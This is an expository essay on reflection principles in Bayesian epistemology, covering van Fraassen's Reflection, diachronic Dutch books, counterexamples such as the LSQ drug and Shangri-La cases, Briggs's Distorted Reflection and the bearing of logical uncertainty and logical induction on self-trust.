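# Self-trust and reflection principles derived from resistance to bounded exploitation

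## Credences, bets and changing one's mind

In the theory of rational belief, self-trust means treating one's own later beliefs as a guide to the truth. A reflection principle states how much of this trust a rational person should have. The best known is Reflection, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. According to Reflection, you should be 70 percent sure now of rain at the weekend, on the supposition that you will be 70 percent sure of it tomorrow.

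Arguments for such principles usually show how someone who violates them can lose money. If her beliefs drift in a direction she could have predicted, she will sell bets today for less than she will pay to buy them back tomorrow, and a bettor who foresees the drift can profit from it. Van Fraassen's argument relied on the sure gain that an ideal bettor could make. Much later, in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) derived a related kind of self-trust from resistance to bettors with limited computing power. Both arguments start from the same few ideas about degrees of belief and bets.

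### Belief as a price

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. The betting tradition treats it as the price a person regards as fair, whether buying or selling, for a bet that pays $1 if the belief is true. For example, the philosopher Hájek has credence 1/2 that a coin will land heads, which corresponds to valuing a $1 bet on heads at 50 cents.

People don't always bet in line with their credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a person who loathes the anxiety of gambling and so refuses even a cheap bet on something she is very confident of. The price is better understood as the one her credence makes fair than as a prediction of what she will do.

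Suppose Nora has credence 0.6 in rain tomorrow and also 0.6 in no rain. She will pay 60 cents for a ticket on each.

| Nora's bet | If it rains | If it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ticket on rain, bought for 60 cents | +40 cents | −60 cents |
| Ticket on no rain, bought for 60 cents | −60 cents | +40 cents |
| Both together | −20 cents | −20 cents |

Each ticket looks fair to her, but together they lose her 20 cents whatever the weather. A set of bets that are each acceptable but together certain to lose is called a Dutch book. If her credences had been 0.4 and 0.4, the bettor would have bought both tickets from her for 80 cents and collected a dollar. The bettor can guarantee a profit with these two tickets unless her credences sum to 1.

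More generally, anyone whose credences break the axioms of probability is open to a Dutch book. The axioms require that no credence is negative, that a tautology has credence 1, and that the credence that one or the other of two incompatible propositions is true equals the sum of the credences in each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* also gives the converse, which Lehman and Kemeny proved independently in 1955, that if the credences obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. Philosophers call credences that obey the axioms coherent.

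Nora's two tickets are together worth exactly $1, but she has priced them at $1.20. The fault is in her opinions, and the 20-cent loss reveals it. She would have the same fault if she refused to bet, never met a clever bookie, or met a clumsy one who took the wrong side of both tickets and lost the money to her.

### Changing credences, and the average

Nora also has a damp cellar. Her credence that a pipe is leaking is 0.3. A plumber will test the pipe tomorrow, and she thinks there is a 0.25 chance that the pressure will drop. Her full opinion divides into four possibilities:

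| | Pressure drops | Pressure holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pipe leaks | 0.225 | 0.075 |
| Pipe is sound | 0.025 | 0.675 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The standard rule for changing one's mind is conditionalization. On learning E, and nothing more, adopt as the new credence in A the old credence in A given E:

Cr(A | E) = Cr(A & E) / Cr(E)

This takes two steps. The person sets their credence in every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1. If the pressure drops, Nora keeps the left-hand column, 0.225 and 0.025, and multiplies both by four, so her credence in a leak becomes 0.9. If the pressure holds, it becomes 0.075 / 0.75, or 0.1. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) recounts David Lewis's proof that, in certain natural learning situations, someone who follows any other rule is open to a Dutch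 book with bets at more than one time.

The two credences that Nora may come to have stand in a fixed relation to the one she has now. Write A for the leak and E for the drop in pressure. Because credences in incompatible propositions add up,

Cr(A) = Cr(A & E) + Cr(A & not-E)

and by the definition of conditional credence this equals

Cr(A | E) × Cr(E) + Cr(A | not-E) × Cr(not-E)

With her numbers, 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.225 + 0.075 = 0.3. Her present credence is the average of her possible later credences, each weighted by how likely she thinks she is to hold it.

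The algebra concerns only Nora's opinions today. Applying it to her future opinions requires the further assumption that she is sure she will conditionalize on the test result, so that Cr(A | E) is what she will believe if the pressure drops. Huttegger's *In Defense of Reflection* (2013) extends the averaging result to infinitely many possible outcomes and allows a second reading, on which the later credences are those she plans to have. On either reading, she is considering those later credences today, and she must already be able to express everything she might learn.

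The assumption about what Nora expects is easy to overlook. Van Fraassen argued in 1995 that conditionalization entails Reflection. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) reports that Weisberg, in *Conditionalization, Reflection, and Self-Knowledge* (2007), found that this argument conflates the opinions a person might in fact reach with the opinions she thinks she might reach. Nora could conditionalize flawlessly tomorrow and still expect today that she will believe whatever the plumber tells her.

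The averaging allows Nora's credence to change, even when she knows which way it will probably go. Her credence is certain to move tomorrow, with a three in four chance of falling by 0.2 and a one in four chance of rising by 0.6. Weighted by their chances, the fall and the rise cancel out. A long record of mostly downward revisions would therefore not by itself show a fault in her credences.

Suppose instead that she gave the pressure drop a chance of 0.4, and still expected her credence in a leak to end at 0.9 if the pressure dropped and 0.1 if it didn't, but still held 0.3 today. Her expected later credence would be 0.42. A bettor could buy a leak ticket from her today for 30 cents and sell it back to her at tomorrow's price, gaining 12 cents on average by her own credences. Adding a side bet on the test would make the gain certain. Van Fraassen's argument uses this strategy.

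### Two strengths of self-trust

The averaging result supports a claim known as no expected net update, or the average claim for short. With Cr₀ for present credence and Cr₁ for later credence, it reads:

Cr₀(A) = the present expectation of Cr₁(A)

A series of credences is a martingale if, at every step, the current credence equals the expected value of the next one. A gambler's fortune in a run of fair games is another example.

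Reflection is more demanding:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

for every value r that the later credence has some chance of taking. Where the average claim compares one number with one other number, Reflection imposes a separate condition for each opinion one might come to hold. Anyone who satisfies all of these conditions satisfies the average claim too. Her present credence is the average of her credences given each later value r, and if each of those is r, the average is her expected later credence.

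A case from Patrick Maher, which Briggs works through, shows that the converse implication fails. Persi, a magician, is going to tell you how a fair coin landed. You are 90 percent certain that he knows, and certain that he is so eloquent that you will believe him completely even if he is guessing. You think he is equally likely to report heads or tails, so your credence in heads tomorrow is equally likely to be 1 or 0. The average is 1/2, which is your credence now, so the average claim holds exactly.

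Suppose you will be certain of heads tomorrow. On that supposition, your confidence in heads today should be 0.95, because there is a 90 percent chance that Persi knew and a 10 percent chance that he guessed, in which case he had a 50 percent chance of being right. Reflection requires your confidence to be 1 instead.

The gap grows as Persi becomes less likely to know. If k is the chance that he knows, your credence in heads, given that you will be certain of heads, is (1 + k)/2. At k = 0 he is only guessing, so this credence is 1/2 and your later certainty has no bearing on the coin. The average claim still holds exactly, because it only excludes errors that don't balance out. A person can satisfy it while expecting her future opinions to be far too confident, as long as she expects the overconfidence to go equally in both directions.

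This affects what a bettor can gain from you. A bettor who buys a ticket on heads from you today and sells it back tomorrow gains nothing on average. But one who waits until you are certain of heads and then sells you tickets at a dollar each gains five cents a ticket on average, by your own present estimate, because you now estimate that those tickets are worth 95 cents. Nora, in the original version of her case, can't be exploited this way, because her credence reaches 0.9 only if the pressure drops, and 0.9 is the credence she now thinks right given that it drops.

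The literature uses names inconsistently. Huttegger separates the conditional claim from the average claim, notes that the conditional one doesn't follow from the averaging results, and calls only the conditional one the "martingale property". Briggs introduces Reflection, roughly, as agreement with one's expected later credence before stating the conditional form. There is more agreement on the substance. Spohn (2023) describes it as well known by now that Reflection holds only under restrictions.

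### Changing one's mind by thinking

In all of this the person changes her mind because she observes something, but people also change their minds by working things out. In 1915 Einstein calculated that his new theory of general relativity entailed an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. His confidence in the theory rightly rose, although he had collected no new data. Conditionalization, as philosophers usually construe it, permits no change of credence without new evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia's account of Bayesian epistemology presents the case as a standing problem for the rule.

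Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives a cleaner example from arithmetic, the 10^100th digit of pi. As far as he knows, nobody has the computing power to find it in a reasonable time, so the sensible response is a credence of about 1/10 in each of the ten possibilities. The digit is fixed, not random, and Yuan's uncertainty about it is logical uncertainty, which is doubt about what follows from things one already accepts.

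The probability axioms, in the form that covers all logical and mathematical truths, rule out the answer "one in ten". A mathematical truth holds in every possibility, so it gets credence 1, and its denial gets 0. If the digit is a 7, a perfectly coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2, a point Garrabrant and colleagues make about an earlier digit. Everyone who answers "one in ten" is therefore open to a sure loss, because a bettor can buy the ticket on the correct digit for 10 cents and collect a dollar.

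The loss is certain only in the sense that mathematics fixes it. A bettor would have to know the digit to inflict it on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Dutch books similarly notes that exploiting some incoherent odds would require knowing a very complicated logical truth. It adds that a person with no idea whether a statement is a logical truth seems more reasonable giving it a credence of 0.5 than being fully confident in it.

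The averaging argument also fails under logical uncertainty. Garrabrant and colleagues use the example of whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd, which a computer can settle. Before you run the program, your credence in "odd" is 1/2, and afterwards it will be 1 or 0. The derivation splits your present credence between a possibility in which the digit is odd and one in which it is even, but one of these is a contradiction, to which the strict axioms give zero credence. So the derivation can't show that 1/2 should be the average of your possible later credences, though that seems right, as it did in the pressure test. If the averaging claim holds for thinking as well as for observing, it needs another justification.

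Huttegger allows for a person who is "just going to think about some topic", a kind of learning with no list of possible evidence, and treats her later credence as an unknown quantity in its own right. Reflection then needs an independent argument, from betting or from accuracy. But his framework still begins with present credences that obey the probability axioms over the worlds she considers possible. Fitting the digits of pi into it would require counting as possible a world in which pi has different digits.

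A further complication is that real reasoners, unlike the textbook one, are embedded in the world they reason about, so their beliefs are among its facts. Reflection calls for credences about one's own later credences. For a person or a program, those are the results of a process that hasn't finished running, and knowing them exactly might require doing the later reasoning in advance. Even a reasoner's present credences may be partly opaque to her, though Briggs's proofs assume perfect introspection. Some sentences about a reasoner's own credences also seem to cause problems. For example, "my credence in this sentence is below one half" is true if her credence in it is below one half and false otherwise.

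So the demand that no bettor could guarantee a gain is too strong for a limited reasoner, who fails it as soon as a sum is too hard to work out. Yuan describes a weaker demand from Garrabrant and colleagues, that no efficiently computable betting strategy should be able to make unlimited money from the reasoner without taking on unlimited risk. They call a reasoner that meets this demand a logical inductor. It is not obvious whether anything like self-trust survives the change, because the averaging argument relied on coherence, which the limited reasoner lacks, and a reasoner that is overconfident as in the Persi case loses money only if a bettor can find when to bet. Which of the two claims must a reasoner satisfy to avoid being exploited, and by which bettors?

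## Van Fraassen's betting argument for trusting one's future beliefs

In his 1984 article *Belief and the Will*, van Fraassen argued that a reasoner must satisfy a principle called Reflection or be open to bets that guarantee her a loss. Reflection states that Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r, meaning that her current credence in A, conditional on her later credence in A being r, must be r. The principle covers any proposition A, however she arrives at the later credence.

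The statistician Michael Goldstein had published much the same argument a year earlier, in *The Prevision of a Prevision* (a prevision is an expected value). His principle was that a person's present estimate of a quantity should equal her present expectation of her later estimate. Applied to a single proposition, this is only the average claim, but applied to every quantity she can estimate, it is at least as strong as Reflection. Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, acknowledged Goldstein's priority and called the two principles equivalent.

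### The three bets

Suppose a roofer is coming to look at Nora's roof. She thinks there is an even chance that by tomorrow evening she will be 80 percent sure the roof needs replacing. She also thinks roofers exaggerate, so supposing she ends up 80 percent sure, she now puts the chance that it needs replacing at only 60 percent.

Let A be the proposition that the roof needs replacing, r the later credence of 0.8, n her present credence of 0.6 in A given that later credence, and d the probability of 0.5 that she will come to hold it. Reflection requires n to equal r. Because it doesn't, a bettor can make three bets with her:

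1. Today he buys a conditional ticket on A from her for 60 cents. It pays $1 if the roof needs replacing, but she refunds his 60 cents and cancels the bet if her credence tomorrow isn't 0.8.
2. Also today, he pays her 10 cents for a side ticket that pays 20 cents if her credence tomorrow isn't 0.8.
3. Tomorrow, if her credence is 0.8, he sells her an ordinary ticket on A for 80 cents.

Nora regards each price as fair when she agrees to it.

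| Bettor's gain | Credence 0.8, roof needs replacing | Credence 0.8, roof is sound | Any other credence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional ticket | +40 cents | −60 cents | 0 |
| Side ticket | −10 cents | −10 cents | +10 cents |
| Closing ticket | −20 cents | +80 cents | no bet |
| Total | +10 cents | +10 cents | +10 cents |

The general formula follows from the same trades. If her later credence is r, the bettor has bought a ticket on A for n and sold a matching one for r, so he makes r − n whether or not A is true. If her later credence is anything else, he makes nothing on those tickets, but the side ticket pays him r − n. He therefore collects r − n in every case. The fair price of the side ticket is (1 − d)(r − n), because Nora thinks the chance that it pays is 1 − d. Subtracting what he paid for it leaves

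(r − n) − (1 − d)(r − n) = d(r − n)

which here is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 cents. If r is lower than n, the bettor takes the other side of every bet and gains d(n − r).

He doesn't need to know anything about roofs. He profits because Nora is willing to sell a bet for 60 cents, on a certain condition, and will buy the same bet for 80 cents once that condition holds.

The same bets work against the person who expects to believe Persi the magician completely. Her credences satisfy the average claim exactly, but her credence in heads, supposing she will be certain of it, is 0.95, and she thinks there is an even chance she will be. With r = 1, n = 0.95 and d = 0.5, the bettor is sure to win 2.5 cents for every dollar ticket. So satisfying the average claim for heads isn't enough to protect her from a bettor who can also bet on what she will believe.

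### What the bets require

The axioms of probability alone don't show that Nora has made a mistake. Her 0.6 is her present price for a bet that may be called off, and her 0.8 is a price she may set tomorrow. As Troffaes and Goldstein observe, the usual formalism doesn't require the two to agree. The connection has to come from bets made at different times, and they provide it only under certain conditions.

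Briggs lists three requirements. Nora must have a definite conditional credence today, she must be disposed to change her mind in a way that leaves her with a definite credence in A tomorrow, and she must give the later credence r some positive probability. The gain is proportional to that probability, d. If Nora thought there was only a 1 percent chance of reaching 0.8, the same gap of 0.2 would yield a fifth of a cent per ticket.

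She must also be willing to take each bet at its fair price. A fair bet gives her no reason to accept it, but the bettor can pay her a small premium on each one, as long as the premiums total less than his guaranteed gain. More subtly, the argument assumes that she will accept bets together if she would accept each one separately. Maher's *Diachronic Rationality* (1992) shows how to avoid this assumption by merging the two opening bets into one. In Nora's case, the merged bet would win her 70 cents if her credence rises to 0.8 and the roof is sound, lose her 30 cents if her credence rises to 0.8 and the roof needs replacing, and lose her 10 cents otherwise. By her credences, its expected value is zero.

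Finally, the bettor must know her credences. He needs n and d today to set his prices, and tomorrow he needs to know whether her credence is 0.8 to settle the side bet and decide whether to make the closing one. Van Fraassen assumes the bettor knows all this, but a real bettor may not.

### Seeing the loss coming

Nora can also work out that she will lose 10 cents if she takes the opening bets, because tomorrow, if her credence has risen, 80 cents will seem to her a fair price. If she declines, she appears to lose nothing, so she declines. The philosopher Isaac Levi raised this difficulty in 1987, and Maher developed it into an objection to the whole argument. Maher concludes that a person can violate Reflection without being willing to accept a sure loss, and that the argument is therefore fallacious.

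She can't avoid the loss by planning to refuse only the last bet. Van Fraassen describes a boy who now values one block at three marbles and knows that in a year he will value one marble at three blocks. He trades three marbles for a block, buys them back a year later for nine blocks, and ends up eight blocks down. Saying that he will surely stop halfway contradicts the story, in which he knows that he will find the second trade fair. Maher's objection avoids this problem because his agent refuses the first trade.

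Maher argues that Nora can decline without going back on her stated credences, even though a credence is supposed to be a price she regards as fair. Someone with credence 1/2 in rain might refuse an even-money bet on it because she will owe tax on any winnings and can't deduct any losses. Her credence is still 1/2, but the tax means that the bet isn't at even odds for her. The closing bet Nora expects to accept tomorrow is like the tax.

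Maher also considers two ways to repair the argument. The first is to make her doubt that the closing offer will come. If she thinks it unlikely enough, and the opening bets are slightly favourable to her, she will take them and may then lose. But she has only risked a loss for the sake of a possible gain, which isn't irrational. The bettor could inflict the loss at will, but a neighbour could also shoot someone who walks past his house, and that doesn't make it irrational to go for a walk. The second repair is to insist that a rational person never expects to make choices that she now thinks are bad. Maher replies that she might expect someone to drug her, and that the claim just restates Reflection, which would make the argument circular.

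Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, answered that the objection assumes, without good reason, that the bettor will stop offering bets once she declines. Skyrms was defending the corresponding argument for conditionalization, but the same reasoning applies to Nora. Suppose she turns down the opening bets and her credence rises to 0.8. The bettor can still sell her a ticket for 80 cents tomorrow. She currently estimates that the ticket will be worth 60 cents, so she expects to lose 20 cents if she buys it, and she thinks there is an even chance that this will happen. Her expected loss from declining is therefore 10 cents, the same as her loss from accepting.

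A small premium then breaks the tie. If the bettor pays her a cent for each bet, she gets two cents today if she accepts, and an even chance of another cent tomorrow whether or not she does. Her expected loss is 7.5 cents if she accepts and 9.5 cents if she declines, so she prefers to accept, knowing that she is bound to lose.

The bettor's threat to come back would also be credible. Suppose he starts with Nora's opinions and conditionalizes. When he learns only that her credence in A is now 0.8, his own credence in A will be 0.6, so he will gladly sell for 80 cents a ticket that he values at 60 cents.

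Skyrms's reply defeats the claim that foresight alone protects her, but it assumes that she can't restrict her own future choices. If she could leave her purse with a friend until the effect of the roofer's visit had worn off, she could decline today and lose nothing tomorrow, while still violating Reflection. The reply also depends on using her present opinion to judge tomorrow's purchase a bad one. If she raised her conditional credence to 0.8 today, the bettor's sure gain would disappear, but she would still buy the 80-cent ticket tomorrow. If her distrust of the roofer is well founded, she would have avoided the Dutch book by adopting a worse opinion.

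Skyrms accepts something close to this. He says Ulysses need not become certain that sailing is safe, given that he hears the Sirens, just to make his later belief agree with conditionalization. In Skyrms's model, the person chooses her rule for revising her beliefs, so she can avoid the loss by choosing conditionalization. Nora may have no such choice about tomorrow's credence. The reply is therefore a better defence of conditionalization than of Reflection.

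The betting considerations are more useful when Nora can choose whether to undergo a change of mind. Maher proves that, with other things held equal, a course that might lead to a violation of Reflection never has higher expected utility than one that won't. If Nora would learn nothing from the roofer except how persuasive he is, she would do better to cancel the visit. But the theorem is about which changes of mind to undergo, and it doesn't show that she should trust the ones she can't avoid.

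### Credences as commitments

Reflection can seem to require great arrogance. Few people would say that if their neighbour becomes 80 percent sure of something, it is 80 percent likely to be true. If Nora's statement of her credence merely reported a fact about her psychology, it would be strange to require her to treat her future credences as so much more reliable than a neighbour's.

Van Fraassen responded with what he calls voluntarism, the view that a person who states a credence expresses a commitment, much as someone who makes a promise does. A promise to marry would be worth little from someone who added that she might not marry even if she promised to. He thought Nora similarly undermines her own judgement if she says that A has a probability other than r on the supposition that she will judge it to be r. *How Liberating Is Van Fraassen's Voluntarism?* (2000) quotes a later remark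 of his that his main argument for voluntarism was still the one in his 1984 article.

By 1995 van Fraassen no longer wanted to rest the case on bets. He thought the betting arguments depended on a possibly over-simple theory of decision, and he kept them only to bring out the issues. Instead, he described a weather forecaster who announces a 50 percent chance of rain on the evening news and updates the figure overnight according to a written manual. Suppose the manual will lead the forecaster to a figure below 20 percent by morning, whatever data arrive. The evening forecast should be the best available estimate of the morning one, but his own procedures guarantee that it isn't. Van Fraassen argued that a forecaster who cared about his work couldn't be content with this, whether or not anyone bet against him.

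From this he drew a general principle, that a person's current opinion must lie within the range of the opinions she thinks she may come to have. Nora's opinion about her roof could easily satisfy it. But van Fraassen also applied the principle to her expectations of other quantities, and from that he derived Reflection. Take the profit she would make by buying a ticket on A tomorrow for r dollars if her credence is then r, and by doing nothing otherwise. Call this profit q:

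- q = 0 if her later credence isn't r
- q = 1 − r if her later credence is r and A is true
- q = −r if her later credence is r and A is false

Provided that she knows her own credence tomorrow, she is certain to expect q to be zero then, because she will either have bought nothing or have paid what she thinks the ticket is worth. The range of her possible later expectations therefore contains only zero, and her expectation today must be zero too. Writing X for the statement that her later credence is r, this means that

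(1 − r) × Cr₀(A & X) − r × Cr₀(not-A & X) = 0

which rearranges to Cr₀(A & X) = r × Cr₀(X). Dividing by Cr₀(X), when it isn't zero, gives Reflection. Nora's expectation of q today is 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.8), or −10 cents, although she knows that tomorrow it will be zero.

The derivation is valid for someone with precise credences who accepts the general principle for every such quantity. It is less clear that the forecaster example gives her a reason to accept it for q, which depends on her own later opinion as well as on the roof. The philosopher Brad Armendt pointed out that the forecaster in the story may have no opinions about his own opinions. Van Fraassen granted that statements about one's own future credences might cause unexpected trouble. The forecaster can also rewrite his manual, whereas Nora may not be able to change how she responds to salesmen.

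Van Fraassen dealt with this last difficulty by asking what is in a person's power. He imagined a scientist who rejects materialism, discovers that a dietary deficiency causes people to believe it, and learns that his own diet will have that deficiency for the next five years. The scientist should say that, now he is forewarned, he will take care to change his mind only for good reasons. If the deficiency would destroy his ability to do that, then whatever he says in five years won't express his opinion, and Reflection won't apply to it.

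Maher rejects the comparison with promising. A credence commits Nora to certain choices if she faces them now, but she can change it tomorrow without breaking her word. When she distrusts tomorrow's credence, she is more like someone who says she would be foolish to promise to marry a certain man. Saying that shows no lack of integrity, and neither woman is predicting that she will act against the commitments she has at the time.

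Maher has the stronger position here, at least for cases like Nora's. Van Fraassen would tell her to allow for the roofer's exaggeration, and she should if she can. But suppose she knows from trying this with other tradesmen that she usually allows too little. Her 80 percent confidence tomorrow will still be an ordinary opinion, formed by listening to someone and thinking about what he said, so it is hard to deny that it is hers. Van Fraassen recognised that fear, fatigue and infatuation fall somewhere between losing one's mind and managing one's opinions well. He also granted that it is normal, and other things being equal permissible, to be irrational. He could therefore excuse Nora for violating Reflection, but he would still call her opinion incoherent, even if her estimate of her own gullibility is exactly right.

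## When distrust of a future self is reasonable

Critics of Reflection describe several people who, like Nora, seem right to distrust a belief they expect to hold. In each case the person reasons well today and still violates the principle.

### Four counterexamples

In a case from the philosopher David Christensen, the drug LSQ makes people 99 percent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. You are certain you will have taken it by tomorrow. Reflection therefore requires you to be 99 percent confident today that you can fly.

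Talbott (1991), in *Two principles of Bayesian epistemology*, argues that ordinary forgetting is enough to make Reflection fail. Suppose you are eating spaghetti for dinner. One day you will have forgotten tonight's meal but will still remember that you eat spaghetti on about one night in ten, so your credence that you ate it tonight will be 0.1. Reflection requires you to have that same credence now, even though the plate is in front of you.

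In the third case, monks escort you to the city of Shangri-La, through the mountains if a fair coin lands heads and by sea if it lands tails. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories of the voyage with memories of the mountains. The coin lands heads, and you are now walking through the mountains, certain of where you are. When you arrive, your memories will be genuine, but you would have the same memories if you had come by sea, so your credence that you came through the mountains will fall to 1/2.

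The fourth is the case of Persi the magician, who will convince you completely of whatever he reports about a coin.

You aren't irrational today in any of these cases, but what goes wrong later differs. The drug gives you a baseless belief, and Persi makes you trust a fairly good source too much. Forgetting deprives you of evidence, but 10 percent is a sensible credence for someone who remembers only her habits. In Shangri-La you lose no memories, and your later doubt is reasonable because you can't rule out tampering that never took place. This last case comes from Arntzenius (2016), *Some problems for conditionalization and reflection*, which first appeared in 2003 and uses five puzzles to argue that rational people can violate both conditionalization and reflection.

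A bettor can still profit. He sells you a bet on the mountain route for a dollar while you are in the mountains, then buys it back for 50 cents when you are in the city. You lose 50 cents without making a mistake at either time.

Persi's case satisfies the average claim, but the other three cases violate it because you know which way your credence will move. A defence of the weaker principle needs exceptions too.

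### Disagreement across time

Christensen concluded that bets placed at different times don't expose inconsistent beliefs. If one friend sells a ticket for 30 cents and another buys it for 60, a bettor can profit by trading with both, but neither friend is irrational. According to Briggs, Christensen thought that a person's disagreement with her later self was no more irrational than the disagreement between the friends.

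Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* defends a general version of this view. He holds that, for judging rationality, the relation between one person at two times isn't importantly different from the relation between two people. He recognises that this conflicts with conditionalization as well as Reflection. If tomorrow's Nora is like a stranger to today's Nora, she has no obligation to respond to the pressure test as today's Nora thinks right.

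Briggs thinks this gives up too much. To draw inferences and make plans, a person needs to agree with her later self more than two strangers would. She must be free to change her mind, but not to adopt a policy that leads to changes she now considers senseless. This is a good reason to keep conditionalization, but it doesn't yet explain why the bets should count against someone who violates conditionalization and not someone who violates Reflection.

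Green and Hitchcock (1994), in *Reflections on reflection*, set aside whether the betting arguments work. Briggs describes their model reasoner, Rational Joe, who sometimes gives his evidence too much or too little weight but corrects the error when he notices it. Joe doesn't expect to err more in one direction than the other, so his present credence equals the one he expects to have. Briggs takes this to mean Joe satisfies Reflection.

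As described, though, Joe is sure to satisfy only the average claim. To satisfy Reflection, his expected errors must balance separately at each credence he might reach. Persi's listener expects to overrate heads as often as she underrates it, but all the overrating happens when she is certain of heads. At a credence of 1 the errors can't balance, because someone who is certain of something can't be too doubtful of it. So if Joe thinks he might become certain of something on insufficient evidence, he violates Reflection too.

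Briggs instead objects that Joe is a poor model for most people. Someone who notices a fault in herself that she can't correct would be unwise to copy him, just as people who lack the virtues of angels would be unwise to copy their policy of never apologising. She violates Reflection even if she doesn't have the fault, as soon as she gives some credence to a future mishap. It is hard to see why admitting that she is fallible should be a mistake.

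### When Reflection does hold

Briggs's own proposal, Qualified Reflection, limits the principle to a person who is certain today of two things about tomorrow:

- Whatever she learns, she will still regard it as supporting A to the degree she does now, so that Cr₁(A | B) = Cr₀(A | B) for every possible piece of evidence B.
- She will become certain of a piece of evidence only if it is true.

Briggs also assumes that the agent knows her present credences exactly, that the possible bodies of evidence exclude one another and cover every case, and that she is certain conditionalization is the right way to update.

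Under these conditions, Reflection follows from the axioms of probability. Her later credence in A will be r only if she learns evidence on which her present credence in A is r. Her present credence in A, supposing that her later credence will be r, is an average of her credences given each possible piece of such evidence. Each of these is r, so the average is r. Nora's pressure test is the simplest example, because only one result leads to each later credence.

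The four counterexamples fail these conditions. You don't expect to respond to Persi's report, or to your memories of the mountains, as your present credences recommend. The drug might make you draw a wild conclusion from true evidence, or make you certain of false evidence that would justify the conclusion, and Reflection doesn't apply in either case.

A case from Luc Bovens is harder to treat as an exception. A scientist at a small-town university has what looks like strong evidence for a ground-breaking hypothesis. She also knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and that they are right to. She expects to receive true evidence and respond to it well, so Qualified Reflection applies. Her present credence in the hypothesis, conditional on her credence being 0.01 in three months, must therefore be 0.01. The more likely she thinks it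 is that her credence will fall to 0.01, the lower her unconditional credence must be now.

Briggs accepts that the researcher should doubt her hypothesis even before the contrary evidence arrives, and this seems right. The researcher doesn't yet know what will be wrong with her result, but she knows how such results usually fare, which is evidence about hers. Unlike someone who expects to take LSQ, she has no reason to think that her later opinion will be worse than her present one.

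### How much to distrust

Few people can be certain they will handle all their evidence properly. Briggs therefore adds a second principle, Distorted Reflection, which corrects for the errors a person expects.

Let X be the statement that her later credence in A is r. X might come true along with any of several pieces of evidence, so let W₁, W₂ and so on stand for X combined with each of them. For each W, the difference r − Cr₀(A | W) measures how far r is too high by her present standards. D is the average of these differences, weighted by how likely each W is if X is true:

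D = Σ [r − Cr₀(A | W)] × Cr₀(W) / Cr₀(X)

The weights sum to 1, because the Ws together cover every way in which X could be true. The r terms therefore average to r, and the Cr₀(A | W) terms average to Cr₀(A | X). So D = r − Cr₀(A | X), which rearranges to

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D

She expects to be too confident of A if D is positive and too doubtful if it is negative. On the mountain path to Shangri-La, r is 0.5 and D is −0.5, which gives the right credence of 1.

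A bettor using van Fraassen's three bets exploits the gap D, so D also determines how much he can make. His sure gain per dollar ticket is d × D, or d × −D if he has to take the other side, where d is again the chance that she will reach the later credence.

With Persi, there is an even chance of a report of heads, which will make you certain but deserves a credence of only 0.95, so

D = (1 − 0.95) × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.05

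and r − D is 0.95, as before.

Briggs then varies the case so that Persi talks faster when he is guessing, although you will believe him regardless. There is now a 0.45 chance of a slow report of heads, which would deserve complete trust, and a 0.05 chance of a quick one, which would deserve a credence of 0.5. This gives

D = [(1 − 1) × 0.45 + (1 − 0.5) × 0.05] / 0.5 = 0.05

The correction is the same whether you expect a small error for certain or a large error that probably won't happen.

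In the simplest version of the drug case, no evidence could justify 99 percent confidence that you can fly, and your later confidence has no bearing on whether you can. D is then 0.99 minus your present credence, so your credence that you can fly, given the later belief, equals your present credence.

Briggs also considers a version in which good evidence is possible. God might descend from the clouds and announce that you can fly, which would justify a credence of 0.99. Without the announcement, the right credence is 0.001. If you take LSQ, you will believe that the announcement happened whether or not it did. On Briggs's figures the chance of an announcement comes to one in a thousand, and it doesn't depend on whether you take the drug. The correction is

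D = 0.989 × N / (N + 0.001)

where N is the chance that you take the drug and God says nothing.

| Chance that you take LSQ | D | Credence that you can fly, given that you will be 99 percent sure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.494 | 0.496 |
| 0.5 | 0.987 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.988 | 0.002 |

A one in a thousand chance of taking the drug is enough to halve your trust in the later belief, because you are equally unlikely to reach that belief legitimately. So even if you are very reliable in general, you can have good reason to distrust your future self on the supposition that you will come to believe something extraordinary.

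Distorted Reflection follows from the axioms alone, so every coherent person satisfies it, including one who distrusts herself for no reason. Briggs compares it to Bayes's theorem, which breaks a probability that is hard to judge into parts that are easier to judge. A person can use Distorted Reflection to work out what follows from the errors she expects, but not whether she is right to expect them.

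### Incoherence and self-doubt

If these people are reasonable, it is puzzling that a bettor can be sure of taking their money. Briggs explains this by distinguishing Dutch books that reveal incoherence from those that reveal only self-doubt.

A person who believes both A and not-A is incoherent, because her beliefs can't all be true. But merely believing that she holds both beliefs doesn't make her incoherent, since that belief about herself could be true and she may have good evidence for it. She must still be wrong about something, because either she has misjudged what she believes or one of her two contradictory beliefs is false.

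Briggs adapts a point from G. E. Moore, that a person can suppose that one of her beliefs is false, to separate the two kinds of Dutch book. Briggs considers the bets that a person's actual credences make fair and works out what they would pay in every possible situation, including those in which she has different credences. The bets show incoherence if she loses in every situation, and self-doubt if she loses only in situations where her credences would lead her to make those bets.

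Nora's two overpriced rain tickets lose her 20 cents whatever the weather and whatever she believes about it, so they show that she is incoherent. For her bets on the roof, suppose her credence never reaches 0.8, so she makes only the two opening bets and loses 10 cents. If her credence had reached 0.8 and the roof had been sound, those two bets would have won her 70 cents. She would then also have bought the closing ticket and lost, but the test keeps her actual bets fixed, so by this test she is only self-doubting.

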